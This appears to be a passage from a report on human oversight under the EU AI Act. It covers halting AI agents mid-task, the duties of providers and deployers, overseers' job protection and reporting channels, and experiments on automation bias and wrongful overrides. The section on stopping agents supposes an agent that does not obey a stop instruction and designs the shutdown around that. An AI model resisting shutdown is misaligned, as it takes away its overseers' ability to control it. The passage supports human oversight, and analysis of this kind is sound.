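The draft standard on human oversight deals with the problem in two clauses, "Reaction timeframe" (5.2.2) and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" (5.2.4). A third clause, "Safe state transition" (5.7.5), concerns the halt itself. DIN sells the full draft, but the free table of contents gives only the clause titles. These do not show whether the draft sets maximum times or what a provider must do if human intervention is infeasible.

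In the table of contents, the first two clauses come under risk management, which suggests that providers will work out the reaction time from each system's risks. The clause on safe states is one of the functional requirements, next to those on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. No separate clause covers intervening in a system that keeps running, though the one on "alert-triggered intervention measures" (5.3.3) may include it.

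### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent does part of its work in systems that its provider does not control, so stopping the agent's model may not stop the work. The recruitment agent from the previous section might have scheduled 300 rejection emails for six o'clock, asked a second agent to check references, and cancelled one candidate's interview to offer the slot to another. If the recruiter stops the model at half past five, the mail server will still send the emails and the second agent will still contact former employers. The first candidate's interview will also remain cancelled, even though nobody else has been offered the slot.

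A stop that covers only the model would therefore miss much of "the operation of the high-risk AI system". On a purposive reading, the stop should also halt whatever the agent has started and can still call off, including scheduled messages, queued payments and other agents working on its instructions. Reversing steps the agent has already completed falls under point (d) instead.

Whether a stop works can depend on the order of its steps. Withdrawing the agent's access to other systems is the surest way to prevent new actions, because it works even if the model does not follow an instruction to stop. But if the stop function needs that same access to cancel emails the agent has scheduled, it can no longer cancel them once the access is withdrawn. The provider could give the stop function its own access, so that it can lock the agent out first and then cancel any pending actions.

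An immediate halt may also be worse than a slightly later one. If the agent has cancelled one interview and is about to book its replacement, letting it finish the booking might be safer, much as a category 1 stop lets a machine come to rest under control. But a faulty agent may finish the step wrongly. A provider could limit this risk by having ordinary software, rather than the model, complete or undo a short list of predefined steps.

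Providers can test in advance when it is safe to halt an agent. AESIA's robustness guide describes checking whether an agent's decisions can lead it into defined "failure states to avoid". A provider could extend this method by halting the agent after each step in a test environment and recording what remains unfinished in every connected system. The results would also show when the stop function needs to do more than halt the agent.

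There is little official guidance on these questions. The Omnibus added a list of technologies for which outside assessment bodies can seek designation, and the list in the Future of Life Institute text includes agentic AI. The list does not specify what such a body should check when somebody stops an agent. The recruiter needs at least a list of the tasks the agent had begun, the systems in which they are still running and the people waiting for an answer.

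## Who provides these powers, and who must use them?

The AI Act requires the provider to make the override and stop powers available and the deployer to put someone in a position to use them, since a stop button is of little use if nobody is allowed to press it. The Act does not expressly require an overseer to reject a wrong output, nor does it expressly protect an overseer who does so against the employer's wishes.

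### What the provider supplies

Under Article 14(3), the provider has to settle, before the system goes on the market, which oversight measures it will build in and which it will leave to the deployer. For the CV-sorting tool that a software firm sells to a supermarket chain, the work could divide like this:

| Power | What the software firm supplies | What the supermarket chain supplies |
|---|---|---|
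| Not use | A way to open applications without a ranking | Recruiters with time to read CVs themselves |
| Disregard or override | A control for adding people to the shortlist or removing them | Permission for recruiters to use it |
| Reverse | A record of the rejections already sent | Someone to contact the applicants and reopen their files |
| Stop | A command that halts the ranking and holds back rejections | A recruiter on duty who may give the command |

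According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the firm's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. They must also state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances can create risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. An overseer can use these details to decide what to check. For example, a recruiter who has read that the tool often misreads two-column CVs can search the excluded applications for CVs in that format instead of opening a few at random.

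The instructions can also specify what kind of person should oversee the system. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, expected the European standard to cover this, including the competence that a deployer's overseers need (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). If a provider writes that overseers need two days' training and should review at most 60 files a day, an authority can check whether the deployer complies. Almost any practice would comply with instructions that say only that a qualified person should review the results, and instructions that vague probably breach Article 13, which requires them to be complete and clear.

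An organisation that turns a general-purpose tool into a CV-sifting agent becomes the provider and must supply these powers itself, perhaps without the technical access it needs. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the relevant rules. Under Article 25(2), the tool's original provider must share documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and access. It is unclear how the two rules interact when a supplier has ruled out high-risk uses.

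### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties and applies from the same dates as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

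The Act defines none of these four things. It sets no qualification, no hours of training and no limit on the number of decisions per overseer. The overseer does not have to be an employee. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. This opinion piece gives no figures on how common the practice is, but Article 26 does not rule it out.

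Authority is easier to check than the other three. If a recruiter needs a manager's consent to change a shortlist, the manager really holds the override power. The chain would then have to train the manager or let the recruiter decide alone.

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. If a measure limits each officer to 60 files a day, the better reading is that a bank can choose its officers and their shifts but cannot give each of them 200 files. The bank might argue that its freedom lets it ignore the limit, but that freedom concerns how it carries out the measure, and the limit is part of the measure.

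The deployer must also monitor the system in operation. Suppose a loan officer notices that a credit-scoring tool is refusing everyone from one town. Article 26(5) requires the bank to suspend use if it has reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, it must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on such systems, without undue delay. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

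The bank must suspend the tool if it has reason to consider that there may be a risk, even without proof. But the Act does not specify who inside the bank makes that judgment. The officer might stop the tool, and a manager might restart it the next day without looking into the refusals. If the officer's warning gave the bank reason to suspect discrimination, restarting the tool would probably breach the duty to suspend it. The bank therefore needs a quick way for officers to report a pattern of refusals to someone who can keep the tool switched off.

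A bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having fulfilled its monitoring duty under the Act. This exemption mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend use seems to remain.

### Logs and impact assessments

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret these logs. Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the logs it controls. A bank whose scoring model runs on the provider's servers may therefore hold only some of the logs.

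These logs may not show what the overseer did. For remote biometric identification systems, Article 12 expressly requires them to identify the people who checked a result. It does not expressly require this for other systems. Their logs must record events that help identify risks and monitor operation, which may not include every override.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may need to establish what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed and which version of the model produced it. If six months was a suitable period for keeping that system's logs, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted them.

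A detailed log can help an overseer, for example by showing that the screen omitted the fact that would have revealed an error. It also lets an employer count each person's overrides and time each decision. Article 26 does not specify whether a deployer may use the logs to rate its overseers, so the answer depends on data protection and employment law.

Some deployers must also describe their oversight arrangements in advance. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. It exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must include how the deployer will implement the oversight measures in the instructions and what it will do if the risks materialise.

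A bank with a credit-scoring tool therefore has to set out its oversight arrangements before first using it. A supermarket chain with a CV-sorting tool does not, even though the tool affects who gets a job, because the chain is a private company that provides no public service.

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results and update the assessment when something in it changes. The amended text that Eduverse reproduces lets the deployer reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. The authority can compare the Article 27 assessment with practice, although the article sets no minimum standard for oversight. If a bank's assessment describes six trained officers and an inspector finds two, the bank will have to explain the difference.

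### Must anyone override a wrong output?

The Act does not expressly require an overseer to override a wrong output. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a system that enables the overseer to do so. The deployer's duty to suspend use applies to the system as a whole rather than to individual outputs.

This does not cover a single error in a system that otherwise works. Suppose a credit-scoring tool confuses an applicant with someone of the same name who has large debts. The loan officer can override the score. The bank probably does not have to suspend the tool over one mix-up, unless it suggests a wider fault. The Act does not expressly require the officer or the bank to correct the result.

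A duty to correct the score can still arise in other ways. If the instructions require overseers to reject any score based on a doubtful identity match, the bank must take measures to ensure that its officers do so. Article 26 also leaves the deployer's other legal obligations intact. Data protection law requires the bank to keep personal data accurate, and discrimination law can forbid it to act on a biased score. An officer may also have a duty under an employment contract, and a doctor may have one under professional rules.

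One could also derive a duty to use these powers from the purpose of oversight, which under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks. If a bank's officers see wrong outputs and routinely let them through, it is hard to say that the bank has assigned anyone to oversee the tool. This argument seems sound for a regular practice but weaker for a single missed error, because even a competent overseer will miss some.

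The Act is more explicit about police searches that use biometric identification on recorded material, such as running a suspect's face through stored camera footage. In most cases the police need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They may request it up to 48 hours late. If the request is rejected, they must immediately stop that use of the system and delete the personal data linked to it. They also may not rely on the system's output alone to make a decision that harms someone legally. These duties fall on the police as an organisation, not specifically on the officer using the system.

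There are practical reasons not to place a personal duty on overseers. If they had to override every wrong output, they would be in breach whenever they missed one, and might reject correct outputs to be safe. The deployer is also better placed to bear the duty, since it decides how many cases each person reviews and how long they have. However, the lack of a personal duty can give overseers a reason to accept every output, since doing so breaks no express rule of the Act and disagreeing often may annoy their employer.

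Sometimes the same person is both deployer and overseer. For example, a self-employed doctor who uses a high-risk diagnostic system in a private practice is the deployer, and so must personally follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if a risk appears.

### Does the overseer have a right to support?

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers who have authority and support. It does not say that overseers can demand these, sue for them, or keep their jobs after using the authority. To enforce the provision, an overseer would have to persuade a national court that it protects overseers as well as the people affected by the system. No court can have applied it yet, because the duty does not begin until December 2027.

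A complaint to the authorities is a more certain route. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority might order the bank to give its officers more time, but it does not represent the officer and need not resolve a dispute over a warning or a lost bonus.

Article 2(11), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers more than the Act does, and encourage collective agreements that do the same. A trade union could, for example, negotiate a limit on files per officer or a ban on using override counts in appraisals.

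Employers have some reason to agree to such terms. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to generalize from, and the finding concerns consultation rather than override powers specifically.

The AI Act itself gives overseers little say. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it subjects them to a high-risk system. This clearly covers a driver whose shifts the system assigns, but it may not cover a recruiter who only reviews the system's rankings.

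### A bank that demands reasons and speed

Suppose a bank authorises its loan officers to override the credit-scoring tool but requires written reasons for each override. It also expects each officer to decide 20 applications an hour. Reading a file and accepting the tool's recommendation takes two minutes, while overriding it and writing the reasons takes 12.

An officer who accepts all 20 recommendations needs 40 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes of the hour. Each override adds ten minutes, so two overrides fill the hour and a third takes the officer over the target. If the tool is wrong about three applicants in every 20, an officer can meet the target only by leaving at least one error uncorrected.

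Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden University, offers a way to analyse such a case in her chapter on Article 14, part of a commentary on the Act that Hart Publishing released in May 2026. The chapter organises the requirements for effective oversight around three markers, which Leiden University's *Human in the loop* lists as the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

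On paper, the officers have authority, because they can change any result without asking a manager. Their comprehension may also be adequate if the bank has trained them and the tool explains its scores. The problem is their environment, since they lose time whenever they use their authority. A provider can greatly improve comprehension through the interface and instructions, but it has little control over a bank's targets.

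Neither rule is objectionable by itself. Written reasons help the bank find faults in the tool and explain its decisions to applicants, and a bank may reasonably want its staff to work quickly. But the bank requires reasons only when staff disagree with the tool, and the target doesn't allow for the time it takes to write them.

The bank arguably breaches Article 26(2), because the "necessary support" for reviewing a credit score must include enough time to do it. The bank could reply that Article 26(3) lets it organise its own resources. That reply is weak, because the bank has this freedom in order to implement oversight, which the target works against. The breach would be easier to prove if the instructions for use set a minimum review time.

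An inspector could compare how often officers overrode the tool before and after the bank introduced the target. A drop in overrides would not prove that the target was responsible, because the provider might have improved the tool in the meantime. The inspector could then have unhurried staff reassess a sample of accepted recommendations. If they found many errors that the officers had let through, the target would be a likely cause.

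The bank could easily fix the problem by leaving the ten extra minutes out of the target. It could also ask for reasons in a random selection of accepted cases, so that accepting a recommendation is not always quicker.

If the bank instead disciplined an officer for missing the target, the AI Act would not expressly forbid it. The officer would have to rely on national employment law, perhaps by arguing that an employer cannot punish someone for doing a task that the Act requires the employer to assign. A contractor of the kind McClune describes might have even less protection, since the bank could choose not to renew the contract.

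McClune argues that the systems penalise the person who can override them. McClune illustrates the demands of an overseer's job with contractors who grade answers for OpenAI. 404 Media reported that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work, which is plausible, but the case doesn't prove it, and these contractors were not overseers of a high-risk system.

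Fink describes a similar problem in public authorities, where civil servants can be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, and calls this setting the human up for failure. Fink's remedy is to define the purpose of oversight in advance and give people tasks they can do well. Fink distinguishes roles that concern the output, the process and accountability. Fink doubts that people are good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but considers them better at giving the people affected a hearing.

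For the bank, this suggests having officers speak to refused applicants, who may know at once that a debt belongs to someone else. Article 14(4)(d) would still require that officers have the power to override, but these conversations would give them better grounds for using it. Fink also warns against relaxing other safeguards just because a person is checking the results.

### Job protection for overseers at digital platforms

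EU law expressly protects some overseers from reprisals, but only at companies that organise work through apps or websites, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. The rule is in Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

Under Article 10(2), platforms must have enough staff to oversee the decisions that their automated systems take or support. These overseers need the competence, training and authority for the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them "where they exercise their functions".

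The first part closely resembles Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but the second has no counterpart there. A delivery platform would probably violate the Directive's rule if it disciplined an overseer who missed a speed target because they had overridden too many account suspensions. The rule would not cover a bank that treated a loan officer the same way.

The Directive does not specify whether the protection covers a wrongful override. The natural reading is that it covers honest mistakes but not abuse. If a platform could punish every override that later turned out to be mistaken, overseers would intervene only when they were certain, and the protection would achieve little. But an overseer who reinstated friends' accounts in return for money would hardly be exercising the function.

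The Directive is also clearer about who must correct a bad decision. If a decision infringes the rights of someone working through the platform, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it within two weeks of adopting it, or to offer compensation if rectification is not possible. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean modifying the system or no longer using it. As in the AI Act, these duties fall on the organisation rather than the individual overseer.

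Overseers still have weaker procedural protection than the couriers and drivers whose cases they review. If a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for exercising their rights under the Directive, the platform must generally prove under Article 23 that it had another reason. That rule covers people "performing platform work", whereas an overseer usually works in the platform's own office. Unless national law provides otherwise, an overseer may have to prove that they were dismissed because of an override.

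Most overseers cannot rely on the protection yet. Member states have to put a directive into national law, and until they do, a worker generally cannot invoke it in court against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026. The day before, three countries (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) had the required laws, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). About half of the other 24 were debating legislation.

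Four countries had transposed the Directive by 3 December, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). The fourth is probably Lithuania, since *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) also counts four and is tagged with Lithuania and the other three. The Commission has urged the remaining governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

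The EU may extend some of these rules to ordinary workplaces. Aloisi and De Stefano note that the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation together do not cover every tool that conventional employers use to manage staff. They want a planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. At the end of November 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt the act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The act would then have to pass through the EU's legislative process before it could help an overseer.

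### Reporting an employer

Outside platform work, Article 87 is the closest the AI Act comes to job protection. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows that the article applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, (EU) 2019/1937, to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive prohibits dismissal, demotion and other retaliation against workers who report through the proper channels and reasonably believe their information is true.

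The protection covers reporting an infringement, so it does not apply to a loan officer who merely rejects 40 scores in a week. If the officer tells the market surveillance authority that the bank's targets make oversight impossible, that is a report about Article 26(2), and the bank may not punish the officer for it. The bank could still try to penalise the officer for the 40 overrides and claim that the penalty is unrelated to the report.

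Timing limits the protection further. Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that protection for reports about the AI Act begins on 2 August 2026. Article 26 does not apply until December 2027, so a recruiter who reports today that nobody can override the CV-sorting tool is not yet reporting a breach of that article. The report might still qualify for protection if it also concerns product safety, consumer protection or personal data, which the Whistleblower Directive already covered.

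The overseer also has to choose where to report. The Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it is competent, and gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, people can use the tool to report possible breaches of the high-risk rules to the AI Office, as well as issues with general-purpose models and with systems that the AI Office supervises directly. But national authorities supervise most other high-risk systems, so a recruiter or loan officer who uses the tool may learn two or three weeks later that the AI Office cannot handle the case.

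## How well do people override wrong outputs?

People who review an AI system's outputs miss many of its errors. They also reject correct outputs, and in two of the experiments below these rejections did more damage than the missed errors. Whether an overseer improves decisions depends on both tendencies and on how often the system is wrong.

### How overrides change the error rate

Suppose a credit-scoring tool gives a wrong recommendation for a share *e* of applicants. A loan officer catches a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct ones. If every override flips the result, turning a refusal into an approval or the reverse, the share of final decisions that are wrong is:

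*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term is the errors the officer misses, and the right-hand term is the errors the officer adds.

If the tool handles 10,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 500 errors. An officer who catches 40% of these corrects 200 and misses 300. If the same officer wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, the officer adds 285 errors. The bank ends up with 585 wrong decisions (5.85%), more than the tool would have made alone. If the officer wrongly overrides only 1% of the correct recommendations, the total falls to 395 (3.95%).

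Under these assumptions, oversight reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is harder with an accurate tool, because more of its outputs are correct and could be wrongly overridden. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and an officer catches 40% of its errors. The officer breaks even by overriding about 2% of the correct outputs, and any more would increase total errors. If the tool were wrong 25% of the time, the break-even point would be about 13%.

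The assumption that an override flips the result suits yes-or-no decisions. It overstates the benefit of overriding when there are many possible answers, since a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The formula also counts all errors equally, but an overseer who adds several small errors may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) cites a paper in which Langer, Baum and Schlicker analyse oversight using signal detection theory. The theory separates how well a person can tell a signal from noise (their sensitivity) from how readily they report one (their threshold). For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output. A loan officer who only becomes more suspicious will override more wrong scores and more correct ones, so *h* and *f*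 rise together. To raise *h* without raising *f*, the officer has to get better at telling wrong scores from correct ones, which usually takes better information or more skill.

### Car prices, skin diseases and knee scans

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the system's overall advice, with or without an explanation, overrode it in 41.9% of the cases where it was wrong. They also overrode it in 30.2% of the cases where it was right. At these rates, about 37% of their final answers would be wrong, compared with 25% for the AI alone.

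Physicians did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After each answer, they saw the answer of an assistant built on a large language model and the sources it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

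That is a clear improvement on working alone, but the published counts imply that the assistant on its own was right in 87.5% of cases. The physicians reached the right answer in only 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant was wrong, and gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. In most of those 67 cases, they stuck to their own mistake. The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model available. A better model would have made fewer errors for the physicians to catch, and more of its answers would have been correct ones they could wrongly reject.

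An older experiment on knee scans is often cited as evidence of automation bias. Researchers in Beijing had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examine 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 errors with the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias.

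The 45.5% is a share of the remaining errors, and it is high partly because the AI had eliminated so many others. Without the AI, the clinicians made about 1,020 errors in 8,000 readings. The 132 cases are 1.7% of all readings, while the AI corrected the clinicians in 833 readings.

Some of the 132 changes from a right answer to a wrong one may not be automation bias, because people can judge the same scan differently on different days. Clinicians also changed from a wrong answer to the right one in about 60 readings where the AI was wrong.

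These three experiments provide enough detail to fill in the whole formula. "Caught" here means that the person ended up with the right answer.

| Task | AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Final answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | 25% | 42% | 30% | 37% |
| Skin-disease questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Knee scans | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 3.6% |

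Only the knee clinicians did better than the AI alone, mainly because they hardly ever rejected a correct diagnosis. In the other two experiments, wrongful overrides caused more than half of the final errors. This fits a review of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Results are much worse in some other settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of the bias). The suggested rating was correct for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% otherwise.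 Very experienced ones managed 45.5%, down from 82.3%. (The match with the knee figure is a coincidence.)

The knee clinicians may have caught so much more because they saw examples of wrong AI diagnoses before they started, and because the screen showed how reliable each diagnosis was. The radiologists instead began with ten correct suggestions in a row. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the preparation.

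These are all laboratory results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Nobody in the experiments faced a patient or a manager, and the AI was usually wrong more often than a product on the market should be. A loan officer who sees one wrong score in a hundred may be less alert than a volunteer in an experiment who sees one in four.

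### Do overseers correct discrimination?

In the examples so far, the overseer could in principle recognise the right answer. Discrimination is harder to spot because each decision may look reasonable by itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

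Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an addition test or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had completed more sums or repaid more money.

One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

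The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italian applicants. Real overseers may not get such an explicit warning, so they could well do worse.

The participants did not follow either AI very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias.

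But aversion did not protect the applicants. An overseer can distrust a tool's correct advice too much and still pass on its bias. If a recruiter makes 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and a biased tool sways only 50 of them toward the man, the recruiter has ignored the tool most of the time but still hired 50 more men than they would have without it.

The participants' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount with or without AI. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People with such preferences can still act on their prejudices if they are given a fair AI and the power to override it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

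*BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people picked the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, although they chose equally between groups without it. The difference between 55% and 90% suggests that no single figure describes how far people follow AI in hiring.

Overrides may fail to correct bias because of "selective adherence", in which people follow algorithmic advice when it matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc described this in 2022 in research on public officials. An overseer who follows advice this way will miss errors that confirm their prejudices. The Joint Research Centre's results only partly fit this account, because the AI neither strengthened nor weakened participants' preferences.

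### Override rates outside the laboratory

Organisations rarely know how many of their systems' outputs are wrong, but they can count how many their staff change. Two European cases are well known because staff changed very few outputs.

Advisers in the Polish employment offices described earlier changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories the algorithm assigned to jobseekers, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. The Constitutional Tribunal objected in 2018 that the government had set the profiling rules by regulation instead of statute, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

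Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the risk level it assigned about 95% of the time. VioGén is still in use, and the Interior Ministry introduced a new version in January 2025.

A low override rate does not prove automation bias. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and officers change 5% of its outputs. If they change exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain. If they pick outputs at random, and each change flips the result, 9.5% of the final decisions will be wrong. The override rate is 5% in both cases, so it cannot show how well officers catch errors.

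People may also accept outputs they know are wrong. The low rate in Poland could reflect the advisers' workload and pressure from managers rather than trust in the algorithm. To tell the difference, someone would have to assess a sample of cases without seeing the system's output and compare the results.

High override rates don't prove good oversight either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites 2018 research by Hoffman and colleagues on 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who appeared to make more exceptions to the test results hired people who did worse on average. This looks like wrongful override in real workplaces, but it is only a correlation. Managers who had weaker applicants to choose from might also have made more exceptions.

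People's reliance on a tool can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. An organisation that measures overrides only in the first month could misjudge how often they will happen in later years.

People do sometimes succeed. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice and people in autonomous cars who intervened when the car was getting into danger. It also lists failures to prevent discrimination in policing, medicine and sentencing.

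### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is older than modern AI. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka and colleagues gave student volunteers a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Some followed the aid's wrong prompts even though valid indicators contradicted them. Others missed problems because the aid gave no prompt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two main reasons why people follow an AI system's incorrect advice. They may overlook signs that something is wrong, or they may think the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts makes both more likely. The strength of this tendency also appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

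Trusting a system more than oneself is often reasonable. Someone who is right 71% of the time, as the physicians were, has good grounds to defer to an assistant that is right 87.5% of the time. But knowing these rates doesn't help them recognise the 12.5% of cases the assistant gets wrong, so they could still approve a diagnosis that their own expertise should have led them to question.

People may also misjudge how easily wrong outputs mislead them. The Beijing researchers interviewed 20 of the knee clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. One thought its mistakes were obvious. The AI misled sports medicine specialists in an average of 1.6 diagnoses each, compared with 4.5 for other clinicians.

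Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that design is only one cause of automation bias, alongside individual, motivational and organisational ones. The previous section gave an example of an organisational cause: the bank's demand for written reasons for every override. An officer who knowingly approves a wrong score to save time is not, strictly speaking, showing automation bias, but the applicant gets the same wrong decision.

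People may get worse at overriding a good system the longer they oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the more capable a system is, the harder it becomes for a person to intervene reliably, because they get less practice at the work. Overseers are then least prepared for the rare cases that most need their skill. A loan officer who has spent five years approving a system's scores may no longer be able to assess an unusual application from scratch.

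### What helps people catch errors?

*Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based personnel selection by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues, found that how thoroughly people verify the AI's output affects the quality of their decisions. Heavy workloads therefore probably harm oversight, since an officer with two minutes per file cannot verify much. But the experiments described above did not vary workload, so they can't show how many more errors people would catch with twice the time.

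**Feedback.** *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on feedback. Participants answered difficult two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of the answers. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Jones and colleagues then measured how often the model persuaded each group in the fifth.

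When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the good model persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so people were no more wary of a model that had been wrong every time. Participants had little chance of noticing the errors themselves because the questions were hard, with an average accuracy of 47% in a preliminary test.

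Overseers often work without such feedback. If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A recruiter does not see how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. The bank does learn whether approved loans are repaid, but this may take years. A loan officer can therefore gain a lot of experience with a tool without learning much about its wrong refusals.

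Even prompt feedback may be less useful with a realistic tool, because an assistant that is always wrong is easier to recognise once people know the answers. However, when Jones and colleagues directly compared an assistant that had been right half the time with one that had never been right, they found no statistically significant difference in how persuasive the two were. The Parliament Magazine piece reports that people in another experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

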